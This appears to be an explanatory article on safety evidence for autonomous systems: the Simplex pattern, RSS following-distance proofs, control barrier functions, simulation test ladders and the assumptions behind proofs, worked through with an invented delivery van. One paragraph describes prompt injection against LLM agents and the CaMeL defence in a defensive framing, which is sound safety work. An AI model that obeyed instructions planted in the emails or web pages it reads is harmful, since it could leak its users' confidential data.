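# Formal guarantees and simulation evidence in safety architectures for autonomous systems

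## The three kinds of evidence and the case used throughout

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. Driverless cars, warehouse robots and software agents are examples. A system's safety architecture is the arrangement of controllers, monitors and fallbacks meant to keep it from causing harm.

Designers need a safety architecture because an autonomous system's main software is usually too complicated to check. A modern driving system uses neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples, to find the road and the obstacles on it. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control* that engineers use machine learning here because nobody can specify the right output for every input, and without such a specification there is nothing to verify the network against. Test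 driving is not a practical substitute. By the figures they cite, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers, and any change to the code undermines the statistics. Designers therefore support their safety claims with other kinds of evidence, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

### The Simplex pattern

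A common arrangement puts a simple, trustworthy component in charge of a complicated, untrustworthy one. Engineers call it the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- The high-performance controller does the ordinary work, and does it well, but carries no guarantee of safety.
- The safe controller, or fallback controller, is much simpler and typically just halts the machine or holds it steady.
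- The runtime monitor checks the system while it operates and decides which of the two controllers is in command.

Their own version runs the neural network and the safety functions on one chip, in two software compartments that cannot interfere with each other. They tested it on a physical pendulum and a small rover.

The idea predates self-driving cars. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented Simplex at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute as a way to upgrade factory and defence software without shutting anything down. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the control software as it ran and insert any bugs they liked at the application level, and their changes could improve the balancing but not worsen it.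 The title of Sha's 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, gives the general principle. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes the approach as a technique for keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the mechanism with a toy example from Sha. It uses two sorting programs, a slow one with a correctness proof and a fast one without. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A timer limits its running time, and a quick check tests whether the output is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The combined system always sorts correctly, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

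In a physical machine, the monitor checks a steering command by where it would take the system, because the command can't be checked against a correct answer the way a sorted list can. Jackson and colleagues describe this test using two sets of states. The safe region contains the states that stay within the system's operating limits and excludes outcomes such as collisions. The recovery region is a smaller set within it, containing the states from which the fallback controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The monitor switches to the fallback controller at the boundary of the recovery region. For a car approaching an obstacle, that boundary is roughly the last point at which full braking can still prevent a collision.

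The fallback need not match the main controller's abilities. Sha and colleagues compare the pair to an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks. The masks are a poor substitute for the cabin, but both keep the passengers breathing. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is new and elaborate, while its secondary controller uses control laws first developed for the 747. Under normal control, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the older design can handle.

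A safety filter is closely related to switching. It changes a proposed action only as much as needed to keep the system within a set of safe states. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this "shielding" and treats it as an alternative to handing over control completely.

Simplex has its own preconditions, and Sha lists three that engineers must verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, the simple component runs on time, and it still works under every fault the designers have listed. Jackson and colleagues add a harder problem for cars. Classic Simplex duplicates the controller but not the perception, the software that turns raw sensor data into a picture of the road, so the monitor may inherit the errors it is supposed to catch. Giving the monitor its own simple perception can also fail. In falling snow, a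 crude obstacle detector either makes the car brake for snowflakes or, with a looser threshold, misses a motorcycle. They propose that the main system select sensor readings as evidence that the road is clear and that the monitor check only that evidence.

### What a design paper can offer in support

A **formal guarantee** is a statement proved about a mathematical model of the system. It is true whenever the proof's assumptions hold, meaning the conditions it takes for granted, such as a minimum braking rate or a maximum sensor error. A guarantee establishes whether the bad event can ever happen, provided the world behaves as the model describes.

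*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a design for cars that Sha co-authored, gives a short proof that the final action always satisfies the safety constraints. When the learned driving system proposes an action that breaks a constraint, the safety layer sends the constraint back and requests another proposal. If the new proposal also fails the check, the safety layer applies its own safe action as a fallback. The final action is therefore the original proposal, the revised one or the fallback. A proposal is used only if it passes the check, and the proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action. For the fallback, the proof assumes that the car starts in a state where a safe action exists and that every such action leads to another state where one exists.

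A **simulation study** is an experiment in which a computer models some or all of the system and its surroundings. It records what happened when a particular version of the system was run through a particular set of situations in a particular simulator. The result is a count or a measurement.

Bansal and colleagues also supply this kind of support. They tested three systems in two scenarios in CARLA, an open driving simulator, running each combination ten times for a total of 60 drives. In one scenario, an obstacle stood in the car's lane and the experimenters prevented the learned system from detecting it. Without a safety layer, the learned system hit the obstacle in every run, while the two versions with a safety layer braked to a stop and hit nothing.

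**Design argument for hardware not yet built.** A hardware-unverified design is a design, or part of one, that nobody has tested on the physical equipment it is meant for. The evidence for it is an argument, based on specifications and experience with similar parts, about how the equipment should perform if every part meets its specification.

Such arguments can be detailed. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) assesses 18 hardware elements of a vehicle meant to drive itself with no human ready to take over: eight for sensing, four for actuation, and two each for computing, networking and power. The vehicle is generic, its parameters are synthetic, and the whole assessment runs in a Python program. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes external controls on AI systems. It is unusually explicit about the status of its assurances,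 which a table comparing it with formally verified monitors lists as "Hypothetical obligations; not proved or measured".

Other papers divide the field differently. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, sorts safety evidence into formal, statistical and empirical, and classifies each paper by the strongest claim that its analysis or tests directly support. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses the same three categories and adds a fourth, operational evidence, meaning behaviour in real deployment. Neither scheme has a category for design arguments about equipment that does not exist. That is reasonable, since such arguments are closer to forecasts than to evidence, but design papers still contain them, often next to theorems and test results.

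One project can also combine the methods. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 formal requirements, proved properties of the design with a verification tool, attached runtime monitors, and then ran the system in simulation and on a physical testbed.

### The ladder of test setups

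Several kinds of test lie between a pure calculation and a vehicle in daily service, and each replaces something computed with something physical. The definitions of the "in-the-loop" setups below broadly follow *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies. The "loop" is the cycle in which the system acts, the world changes and the system senses the change.

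| Setup | What becomes physical | What stays computed or staged |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | Nothing | Everything, including the driving logic |
| Software-in-the-loop | Nothing yet, but the real control software replaces the model of it | Sensors, vehicle, road and traffic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | A real computer, sensor or actuator | The inputs to that part, and the rest of the vehicle |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A whole moving vehicle, with its mass, brakes and wiring | Some or all of what the vehicle senses |
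| Mixed reality | The surroundings, which real sensors now record | The objects that software inserts into the sensor data |
| Closed track | The other vehicles and obstacles | The events, which testers arrange in advance |
| Supervised operation | Public roads, with traffic and weather that nobody arranged | Nothing computed, but a person stands ready to take over |
| Deployment | No further equipment; the system now works without that person | Nothing |

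Vehicle-in-the-loop testing is a large jump because it brings in a real car. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) reports tests of Openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, in three kinds of simulation. In the vehicle test, a real car ran on a dynamometer, a rig that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. Commands travelled over the car's own internal network, and the researchers measured the car's response. This was the slowest and most expensive of the three tests. Mixed-reality testing takes the car off the rig. Sim-on-Wheels, one of the systems in Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey, combines a real vehicle, sensors and control with virtual road users, so a pedestrian can step out in front of the car without anyone being at risk. On a closed track, the other road users are physical too. The test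 vehicle described in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) drives on a proving ground with real scenery and weather, a person on board and a second real vehicle nearby.

The names of the rungs are less reliable than the table suggests. *The CAT Vehicle Testbed* (2018) uses "hardware in the loop" for a setup that includes an entire car, which most authors would now call vehicle-in-the-loop. In the Openpilot study, "model-in-the-loop" refers to an open-loop test in which the perception software processes images while the simulated car follows a fixed path, so the software cannot change where the car goes. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the labels do not show which components are real, and they record six of them separately: the road and its conditions, the other road users, sensing, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, its steering and braking, and the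 computer with its driving software.

The distinction between real and simulated is too coarse for some parts. *A Method for Classifying Test Bench Configurations in a Scenario-Based Test Approach* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2019) adds a middle category, "emulated", for physical stand-ins. Its example is a car-shaped balloon, which a vehicle can drive towards but a sensor may register differently from an actual car.

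Whether a higher rung gives a better test depends on the claim. A real brake matters a great deal to a claim about stopping distance but hardly at all to one about which lane the software chooses. Lambertenghi and colleagues do not assume that more physical components mean stronger evidence. Steimle and colleagues recommend simulation wherever it is valid for the purpose, because it is repeatable, can run faster than real time and endangers nobody. The ladder helps locate the reality gap, which is the difference between what a simulation shows and what the physical system does in the same situation. The gap can enter through any component that is still simulated.

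### An invented van

The van in the following example and the claims made about it are invented. The example is simple enough to calculate with, and it has the same mixture of evidence as many published designs.

A team designs an automated delivery van on the Simplex pattern. A learned controller drives. A runtime monitor tracks the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is shrinking, and if the gap becomes too short for the current speed, a fallback controller applies the brakes. The monitor is to have a computer of its own, separate from the one that runs the learned controller, so that a crash or a slowdown in the driving software cannot hold it up. In their design paper the team make three claims:

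- **(a)** The van provably never hits the vehicle ahead.
- **(b)** The van had 0 collisions in 1,000 simulated episodes.
- **(c)** The monitor will react within 0.5 seconds on its separate safety computer, which has not been built.

Claim (a) is a formal guarantee. The team wrote equations for the van, the vehicle ahead and the monitor, listed their assumptions and proved that the distance between the two vehicles never reaches zero.

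Claim (b) comes from a software-in-the-loop simulation study. The van's real control software, including the monitor, ran on ordinary office computers with simulated sensors, streets and traffic. An episode is one simulated drive with a set starting point and a set end.

Claim (c) concerns a design that has not been verified in hardware. The safety computer exists only as a specification and a circuit diagram, and the team estimated the half-second reaction time from the published speeds of its parts. That time runs from the sensor reading that reveals an unsafe gap until the brake command leaves the computer. At 50 km/h, a van covers about 7 metres in half a second.

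The paper states all three claims in one paragraph of its summary, in the same confident tone and without evidence labels, which are short tags showing what kind of support each claim has. The claims are also less separate than they look, because one assumption in the proof of claim (a) is the half second from claim (c).

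## How to read a formal guarantee

The van team's claim (a), that the van provably never hits the vehicle ahead, is a theorem about equations. To find out what it means for a van on a road, a reader has to dig five things out of the proof:

1. The property proved. What event does the proof rule out? "Never hits the vehicle ahead" says nothing about a cyclist from a side street or the lorry behind.
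2. The system model. Which equations stand in for the van, the road and the other traffic, and what do they omit?
3. The assumptions. Some appear in the theorem itself. Others sit in a definition, a remark or the middle of the proof.
4. The range. Does the result hold from every starting state or only from some? Does it hold for all future time or for the next few seconds?
5. The kind of conclusion. Does the theorem exclude the event outright, or only bound its probability?

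### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A well-known theorem covers almost exactly the van's situation. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, set out to express the ordinary rules of careful driving in mathematics. They named the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its first rule is not to hit someone from behind.

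The basic model for this rule has two vehicles driving in the same direction along a single lane, and neither can leave the lane or roll backwards. The rear vehicle knows the gap and both speeds, so the model excludes sensor error. It also excludes breakdowns. RSS deals with what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call nominal safety, which concerns whether a vehicle makes safe decisions when everything works. They distinguish this from functional safety, which concerns hardware faults and software bugs.

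Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, derives the required gap step by step, starting from the worst behaviour that the model allows. The vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can until it stops. The van takes a moment to respond, accelerating as hard as it can during that time, and then brakes too.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the van |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear vehicle (the van) | 20 m/s |
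| v_f | Speed of the front vehicle | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time: the longest delay before the van starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| a | The van's maximum acceleration during that delay | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | The braking rate that the van always achieves or exceeds | 6 m/s² |
| b_max | The hardest braking assumed of the front vehicle | 8 m/s² |
| d | The minimum safe gap | To be found |

During the response time the van travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). The van's braking distance is therefore (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min), and the front vehicle's is v_f²/(2·b_max). To avoid a crash, the van's total distance must be smaller than the front vehicle's braking distance plus the original gap. Rearranging gives the minimum gap:

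d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, d is zero. The formula compares only the positions where the two vehicles stop, but they might touch earlier. To cover this case, the proof assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. Under this assumption, once the van is the faster vehicle, it stays faster until both have stopped, and the gap keeps shrinking. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so the proof needs to check only those two moments.

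During the response time, the van travels 10 m from its original speed and another 0.375 m from accelerating. It is then moving at 21.5 m/s and needs another 38.5 m to stop. The vehicle ahead needs 25 m to stop, so the minimum gap is 10 + 0.375 + 38.5 − 25, or about 23.9 m.

The answer depends heavily on the parameters, which authors sometimes define differently. Hasuo defines b_min as the hardest comfortable braking, and cites example values of 0.3 s for response time, 2 m/s² for maximum acceleration, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max. At the van's speed those values give 34.1 m, despite the quicker response. The value of b_max is also a choice, and the proof no longer applies if the vehicle ahead brakes harder than that. A van that allowed for the vehicle ahead stopping dead would have to keep 48.9 m behind it.

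The formula covers a single emergency stop. To justify the word "never", Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a rule of behaviour and an induction. They call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. For the first ρ seconds of a dangerous situation, the rear vehicle may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the vehicle has stopped. A stopped vehicle must not set off while the situation is dangerous.

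Suppose the gap is safe. If it stays safe, no collision can happen, since the gap would have to become dangerous first. If it does become dangerous, the rule takes effect, the formula guarantees room to stop, and the episode ends with a safe gap or a stationary van. The same reasoning applies to every later episode in the drive. The proof for Synergistic Simplex assumes a similar step.

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes the horizon differently, presenting RSS and related methods as guaranteeing that a vehicle will not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds. A two-second guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover the third second unless the vehicle can always renew the guarantee in time. The induction proves that it can in the single-lane case.

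RSS aims to ensure that the vehicle is never part of the cause of an accident, where "cause" follows the duty of care in tort law. This is a weaker property than never being in an accident, since a vehicle could follow RSS perfectly and still be hit repeatedly by bad drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway with other cars on every side. Staying in the car park is the only way to avoid ever being in that position, and the car in the middle can do nothing if another swerves into it.

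The no-collision proof holds only if all the vehicles follow the rules. Hasuo compares this to a contract in which each vehicle's proof assumes that the others behave responsibly, and each vehicle must do the same in return. Part of the contract remains informal. Nobody has given a definitive mathematical definition of "don't cut in recklessly", and Hasuo acknowledges that his argument that a vehicle respects such principles is not a theorem in the strict sense.

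If the van team's proof follows RSS with the values above, it supports claim (a) only under certain conditions. On a single lane, a van that starts with a gap larger than d will not run into the vehicle ahead at any point in the drive, provided that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², the van can always brake at 6 m/s² or more, and the van starts braking within half a second. Claim (c) does not quite establish the last condition, because its half second excludes the time the brakes take to act on the command.

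### What a machine-checked proof adds

The condition that b_min is smaller than b_max is easy to miss. In the original RSS paper, the lemma that states the gap formula does not include it, and it appears in passing partway through the proof.

Without it the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose the van can brake at 8 m/s² and the loaded lorry ahead at only 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula then gives a negative number, which means no gap is needed. But in the first half second the van covers 10.4 m and the lorry 9.5 m, and the van keeps closing until their speeds match, so it needs a gap of about 2.4 m. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) identified these mid-braking collisions in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* and added a correction for them.

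A machine-checked proof makes this kind of slip much harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) rebuilds the lengthwise part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. A theorem prover is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by its rules of logic. This version states the inequality as a precondition, along with a positive response time and a safe initial gap. The theorem is false without the inequality, so a sound prover could not have accepted a proof that left it out.

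In each cycle of the model, a controller picks an acceleration for each car, and then the cars move for at most ρ seconds. When the gap is safe, the controller may pick any acceleration within the limits. The theorem therefore covers every controller that stays within those limits, however it was designed. A Simplex architecture needs this generality when a neural network does the driving.

The proof centers on a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every cycle. In this proof, the invariant is that the rear car, braking at b_min, would stop behind the point where the front car would stop if it braked at b_max. For two vehicles at 20 m/s, the stopping distances are 33.3 m and 25 m, so the invariant requires a gap of only 8.3 m. The other 15.6 m of the van's 23.9 m gap allows for the half second before it reacts.

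A human still had to find the invariant. In principle a computer can settle the remaining arithmetic by itself, but the formulas were too complicated for it to finish in reasonable time, so Strauss and Mitsch had to split them into smaller lemmas.

They also proved that the gap is minimal, which the original paper had not done. If the cars start even slightly closer than d, some run of the model ends in a collision. A minimal gap helps traffic flow, because the cars keep no more distance than is necessary to avoid collisions in the model. But it also means that the 23.9 m includes no hidden margin, so any allowance for error has to come from choosing cautious parameters.

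Strauss and Mitsch also used the formal model to derive runtime monitors, which compare what a car does with what the model permits. In one simulated test, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that accelerated for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when braking could still have prevented the collision that followed.

The prover certifies only the reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion. The motion model leaves out tyre friction, and Strauss and Mitsch had not yet verified the rules for sideways movement. They also translated controllers from the model into Python and proved that the translation preserves safety, under the simplifying assumption that computer arithmetic has no rounding error.

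### Control barrier functions

RSS gives rules for particular traffic situations. Control barrier functions are a more general way of proving that a machine stays within safe limits, and engineers have applied them to cars, drones and walking robots. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys the method.

The designer starts by choosing a function h that gives a number for every state x of the machine. The safe set consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. To keep the machine inside, the controller must limit how fast h falls:

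ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a function that equals zero at zero and increases with h. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, the machine has at least one available action that satisfies this condition.

At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall further and the state cannot leave the safe set. Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a condition at the boundary is enough to identify the sets that a system never leaves. The newer condition applies throughout the safe set and tightens gradually as the state approaches the boundary. Some earlier versions required that h never fall at all, so a robot could never move closer to a wall. Ames and colleagues regard this requirement as stricter than necessary.

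For example, suppose a robot drives towards a wall at speed v. Let x be its distance from the wall in metres, with h(x) = x and α(h) = 0.5·h. Since the distance shrinks at speed v, ḣ = −v, and the condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) becomes v ≤ 0.5·x. The permitted speed is therefore proportional to the remaining distance: 2 m/s at 4 m, 0.5 m/s at 1 m, and 5 cm/s at 10 cm. Even if the robot always drives at the limit, it covers only about 39% of the remaining distance each second and never reaches the wall.

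This condition also yields a safety filter. Suppose the main controller commands 1 m/s throughout. The filter passes this command unchanged at 4 m, but at 1 m it cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s, the closest permitted value. For machines with several motors, the filter finds the closest permitted action by solving a small optimisation problem at each step.

For car-following, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τ·v, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead, v is the follower's speed and τ is a minimum time gap. They demonstrated this on small wheeled robots. For the van at 20 m/s, a time gap of 1.2 seconds would require 24 m, which happens to be close to the RSS distance.

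The wall example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, but a real robot has mass and limited brakes. If it is 2 m from the wall, moving toward it at 3 m/s, and can brake at no more than 1 m/s², it needs 4.5 m to stop. It will hit the wall even though h = 2 and the state counts as safe.

*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) examines this failure for a robot between two walls. The robot left the permitted area with a filter based on distance alone, with the same filter after α was retuned, and with full braking from the start. Retuning helped only briefly, because the safe set included states from which no action could keep the robot in that area. Subtracting the stopping distance fixes this and gives h = x − v²/(2·u_max) for a robot moving towards the wall, where u_max is its maximum braking rate. The robot in the previous paragraph then has h = 2 −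 4.5 = −2.5, which correctly classes it as unsafe.

A designer can also build h from a fallback manoeuvre. Ames and colleagues define h as the lowest value that some safety measure, such as the distance to an obstacle, would reach if the fallback took over now. If h is not negative, the fallback still works from the present state. The set of such states is the recovery region of the Simplex pattern in different notation. The van's actual gap minus d plays much the same role as h.

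A paper that rests its guarantee on a control barrier function h needs a proof that h is valid for the machine's real actuator limits. The basic filter formula in the survey assumes that the actuators have no limits. Lin and colleagues warn that using an unverified function in such a filter leads to unjustified safety claims.

A graph in which h stays well above zero does not show that the machine has a wide safety margin. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any valid h, one can construct another with the same safe set and any positive values at chosen points inside it, so only the sign of h has a fixed meaning. They propose a better measure instead, the share of its full control strength that the machine needs to hold the boundary. If that share exceeds 1 anywhere on the boundary, the machine cannot be guaranteed to stay inside.

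The survey's main theorem also guarantees that if noise or modelling error pushes the machine out of the safe set, a controller that satisfies the condition will steer it back. This is useful if the boundary is a lane marking, but if it is a wall, the machine will have hit it before the controller can steer it back.

### Certain and probabilistic guarantees

The guarantees described so far are deterministic, meaning that the bad event never happens while the assumptions hold. For learned components such as image recognition, engineers may be unable to write down assumptions that support such a strong conclusion. The alternative is a probabilistic guarantee, typically of the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of failure is at most ε".

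The simplest version of a formal guarantee comes from counting failure-free trials. If the true failure probability were greater than ε, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Testers choose n large enough that (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, they need 299 trials without a failure.

ε limits how often the system fails, and δ limits how often the test passes a system that exceeds that limit. A system that fails in slightly more than 1% of cases would still pass this test almost one time in twenty.

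Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if a system fails with a small probability p per trial, a run of 1/p trials will show no failures at least 13% of the time. The true figure is nearer 37%, and shorter tests mislead more often. The researchers want fewer than one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, and they estimate that supporting such a claim would take about 30 billion miles of test driving.

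The counting argument requires the trials to be independent draws from the distribution of situations the system will meet in use. Consecutive frames of one video are not independent, and a test set recorded in summer does not have the same distribution as a year of driving.

Some tests break the assumption on purpose. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, trained a simulated pedestrian to cross the road in ways that bring it inside the car's RSS distance. It could choose speeds of up to 10 m/s, about a sprinter's pace. They then computed the share of all scenarios that the car handled correctly, from the random early ones to the adversarial later ones. The method is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the percentage doesn't estimate how often the car would fail in traffic, and training the pedestrian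 for longer could change it without any change to the car.

A single safety claim can contain both kinds of guarantee. The RSS paper treats driving decisions deterministically and sensing probabilistically. It argues that about 100,000 hours of recorded data can be enough to reach the one-in-a-billion target, because redundant sensing systems would rarely fail together. This 10,000-fold reduction in data depends on the sensing systems being independent, but heavy snow could blind a camera and a laser scanner at once.

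A deterministic proof can also depend on a probability that it doesn't state. If the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than b_max on 99.9% of occasions, a theorem that assumes it never brakes harder is still correct, but its guarantee does not apply to the other 0.1%. Koopman and colleagues say that choosing worst-case values that are only probably true "simply buries the problem".

### A software agent

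Guarantees for software agents can be read the same way. CaMeL, described in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, protects agents built on large language models against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. An ordinary sandbox that allows email cannot stop a planted instruction from mailing out confidential data. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL labels data by origin and checks each tool call against a security policy when the call is executed. It therefore aims to guarantee that the agent makes no tool call the policy forbids, not that the agent is never fooled. CaMeL treats the language model as a black box, like the learned controller in Simplex, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about how the model behaves. It does rely on the labels, the policies and the interpreter that runs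 the agent's plan, and if a policy permits a harmful action, the check will let it through. The interpreter uses a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features inherited from Python prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. The paper proposes instead a small language designed for security, with bounded loops and simple, explicit conditions.

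## Checking a proof's assumptions against real conditions

The proof behind the van's claim (a) assumes that the van can always brake at 6 m/s² or more. Suppose worn tyres on wet leaves cut this to 3 m/s², while the vehicle ahead, on a clean stretch of road, still brakes at 8 m/s². The van's braking distance doubles from 38.5 m to 77 m, and the gap it needs rises from 23.9 m to about 62.4 m. The monitor still calculates with 6 m/s², so it lets the van follow at 23.9 m. If the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop, the van hits it at about 55 km/h in the model's worst case.

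*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) separates an abstract guarantee, which concerns a model, from an operational guarantee, which concerns a real machine in real surroundings. The abstract guarantee implies the operational one only when its assumptions are true of that machine in those surroundings. If one of the assumptions doesn't hold on a particular road, the theorem remains true but doesn't guarantee how the vehicle will behave there.

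Published papers often leave the reader to work out what a proof assumes. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical machines, and labelled each by subject. Of the labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. These figures cover only the assumptions researchers wrote down, and engineers may check more. The sample also leans towards modelling work, and page limits may have kept some assumptions out of print.

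### A checklist in four groups

The table sorts the assumptions behind claim (a) and names the evidence that would support each group.

| Group | What the van's proof takes for granted | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The van always brakes at 6 m/s² or more | Braking tests of the real van with a full load and worn tyres, on the worst surfaces and steepest slopes it may use; regular brake checks in service |
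| Perception | The van detects every vehicle ahead and knows the gap and both speeds | Detection rates, measurement errors and delays from real sensors, compared with an independent measurement, in every permitted kind of weather and light |
| Behaviour of others | The vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², and nobody cuts in too close | Recordings of real traffic on the van's routes, including the rare extremes |
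| Completeness | Keeping clear of the vehicle ahead covers the harm that matters | A systematic hazard analysis and a comparison with accident records |

A proof can still be useful when one of its assumptions lacks evidence, but the claim must state that assumption as a condition. For example, a proof can support the claim "The van never hits the vehicle ahead if its brakes always deliver 6 m/s²" even if nobody has tested the brakes.

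### Physics

Koopman and colleagues examined the physical conditions that the RSS gap formula depends on. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the work and employed one of the researchers. Koopman and colleagues accept the formula for ordinary situations but see a problem with its inputs, several of which change from one stretch of road to the next.

Friction is the most important condition to check, because on a level road a vehicle cannot brake harder than the friction coefficient times 9.81 m/s², however good its brakes are. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler et al., 2022) uses coefficients of 0.8 for dry asphalt, 0.64 for wet asphalt, 0.41 for snow or wet leaves and 0.14 for glaze ice or aquaplaning. These limit braking to about 7.8, 6.3, 4.0 and 1.4 m/s² respectively. The van can therefore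 just reach its 6 m/s² on a wet road, but not on snow. If the vehicle ahead has enough grip to brake at 8 m/s², the van needs a following distance of about 43 m on snow and 154 m on glaze ice.

Slopes and bends also reduce braking. On a 10% downhill grade, gravity reduces both vehicles' braking by roughly 1 m/s², which raises the gap the van needs from 23.9 m to about 28 m. In a bend, the tyres use the same grip to turn and to brake. If a van has 7 m/s² of total grip and takes a bend of 100 m radius at 20 m/s, turning uses 4 m/s². The turning and braking forces act at right angles, so about 5.7 m/s² is left for braking, which is below the proof's minimum.

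Koopman and colleagues also list factors in the vehicle itself: overheated brakes, brakes wet from a puddle, worn pads, cold tyres, shallow tread and interference from the stability control system. A depot inspection would find worn pads but not brakes that later get wet on the road.

A slippery road is less of a problem when both vehicles have equally poor grip. If both can brake at only 3 m/s², the van needs a gap of about 21 m, slightly less than on a good road, because the vehicle ahead also takes longer to stop. The danger comes from a difference in grip, which can arise within a single lane. In one of Koopman and colleagues' examples, the leading car brakes in wheel tracks that traffic has cleared of snow, while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. A weather service that reports average conditions over a kilometre cannot rule out such a difference.

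### Perception

RSS assumes that the gap between vehicles and their speeds are known. Real sensors are noisy, and Koopman and colleagues point out that there is always some chance of a run of bad readings long enough to cause a crash. Taking more readings makes this less likely, but a vehicle that needs to brake has little time to collect them.

A proof can include a precise perception assumption. Li and colleagues cite one safety proof that holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, a condition a reader can test against sensor logs. They recommend that authors state such limits for noise, delay and missed detections, and show how the guarantee changes as the limits loosen.

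Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, a forerunner of Synergistic Simplex, give an unusually explicit example. Their safety layer finds obstacles with a geometric algorithm that works on data from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. For the simulated scanner in their tests, the algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance x whose height y, in metres, satisfies

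y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

The guarantee has three further conditions. The obstacle must be wider than the spacing between neighbouring beams. It must lie beyond the point where the lowest beam meets the ground, which is 6.7 m away for one real set of scanner parameters. Each beam must also return from the first obstacle it meets, a condition that can fail in fog, rain or dust.

At its speed of 20 m/s, the van needs 48.9 m to stop behind a stationary obstacle. Under the inequality, detection at that distance is guaranteed only for obstacles about 1.8 m tall or more. Bansal and colleagues take the back of a saloon car to be 0.75 m high, and the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of that height only within about 21 m. It may well detect the car sooner, but the proof does not guarantee this.

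### Other drivers, and the property itself

The van team can test its own brakes but not those of other vehicles. Most vehicles cannot brake much harder than 1 g (9.81 m/s²), but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this limit is universal, since owners fit better brakes and stickier tyres. Even a standard car can stop faster than its brakes allow if a boulder falls in front of it. Another driver can also cut in too close, or the vehicle ahead can swerve away and reveal a much slower one.

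Traffic recordings can show how hard drivers brake on the van's routes and how often they cut in. A single counterexample in the recordings can refute a limit that the proof assumes, but the absence of one can't prove that the limit will never be exceeded.

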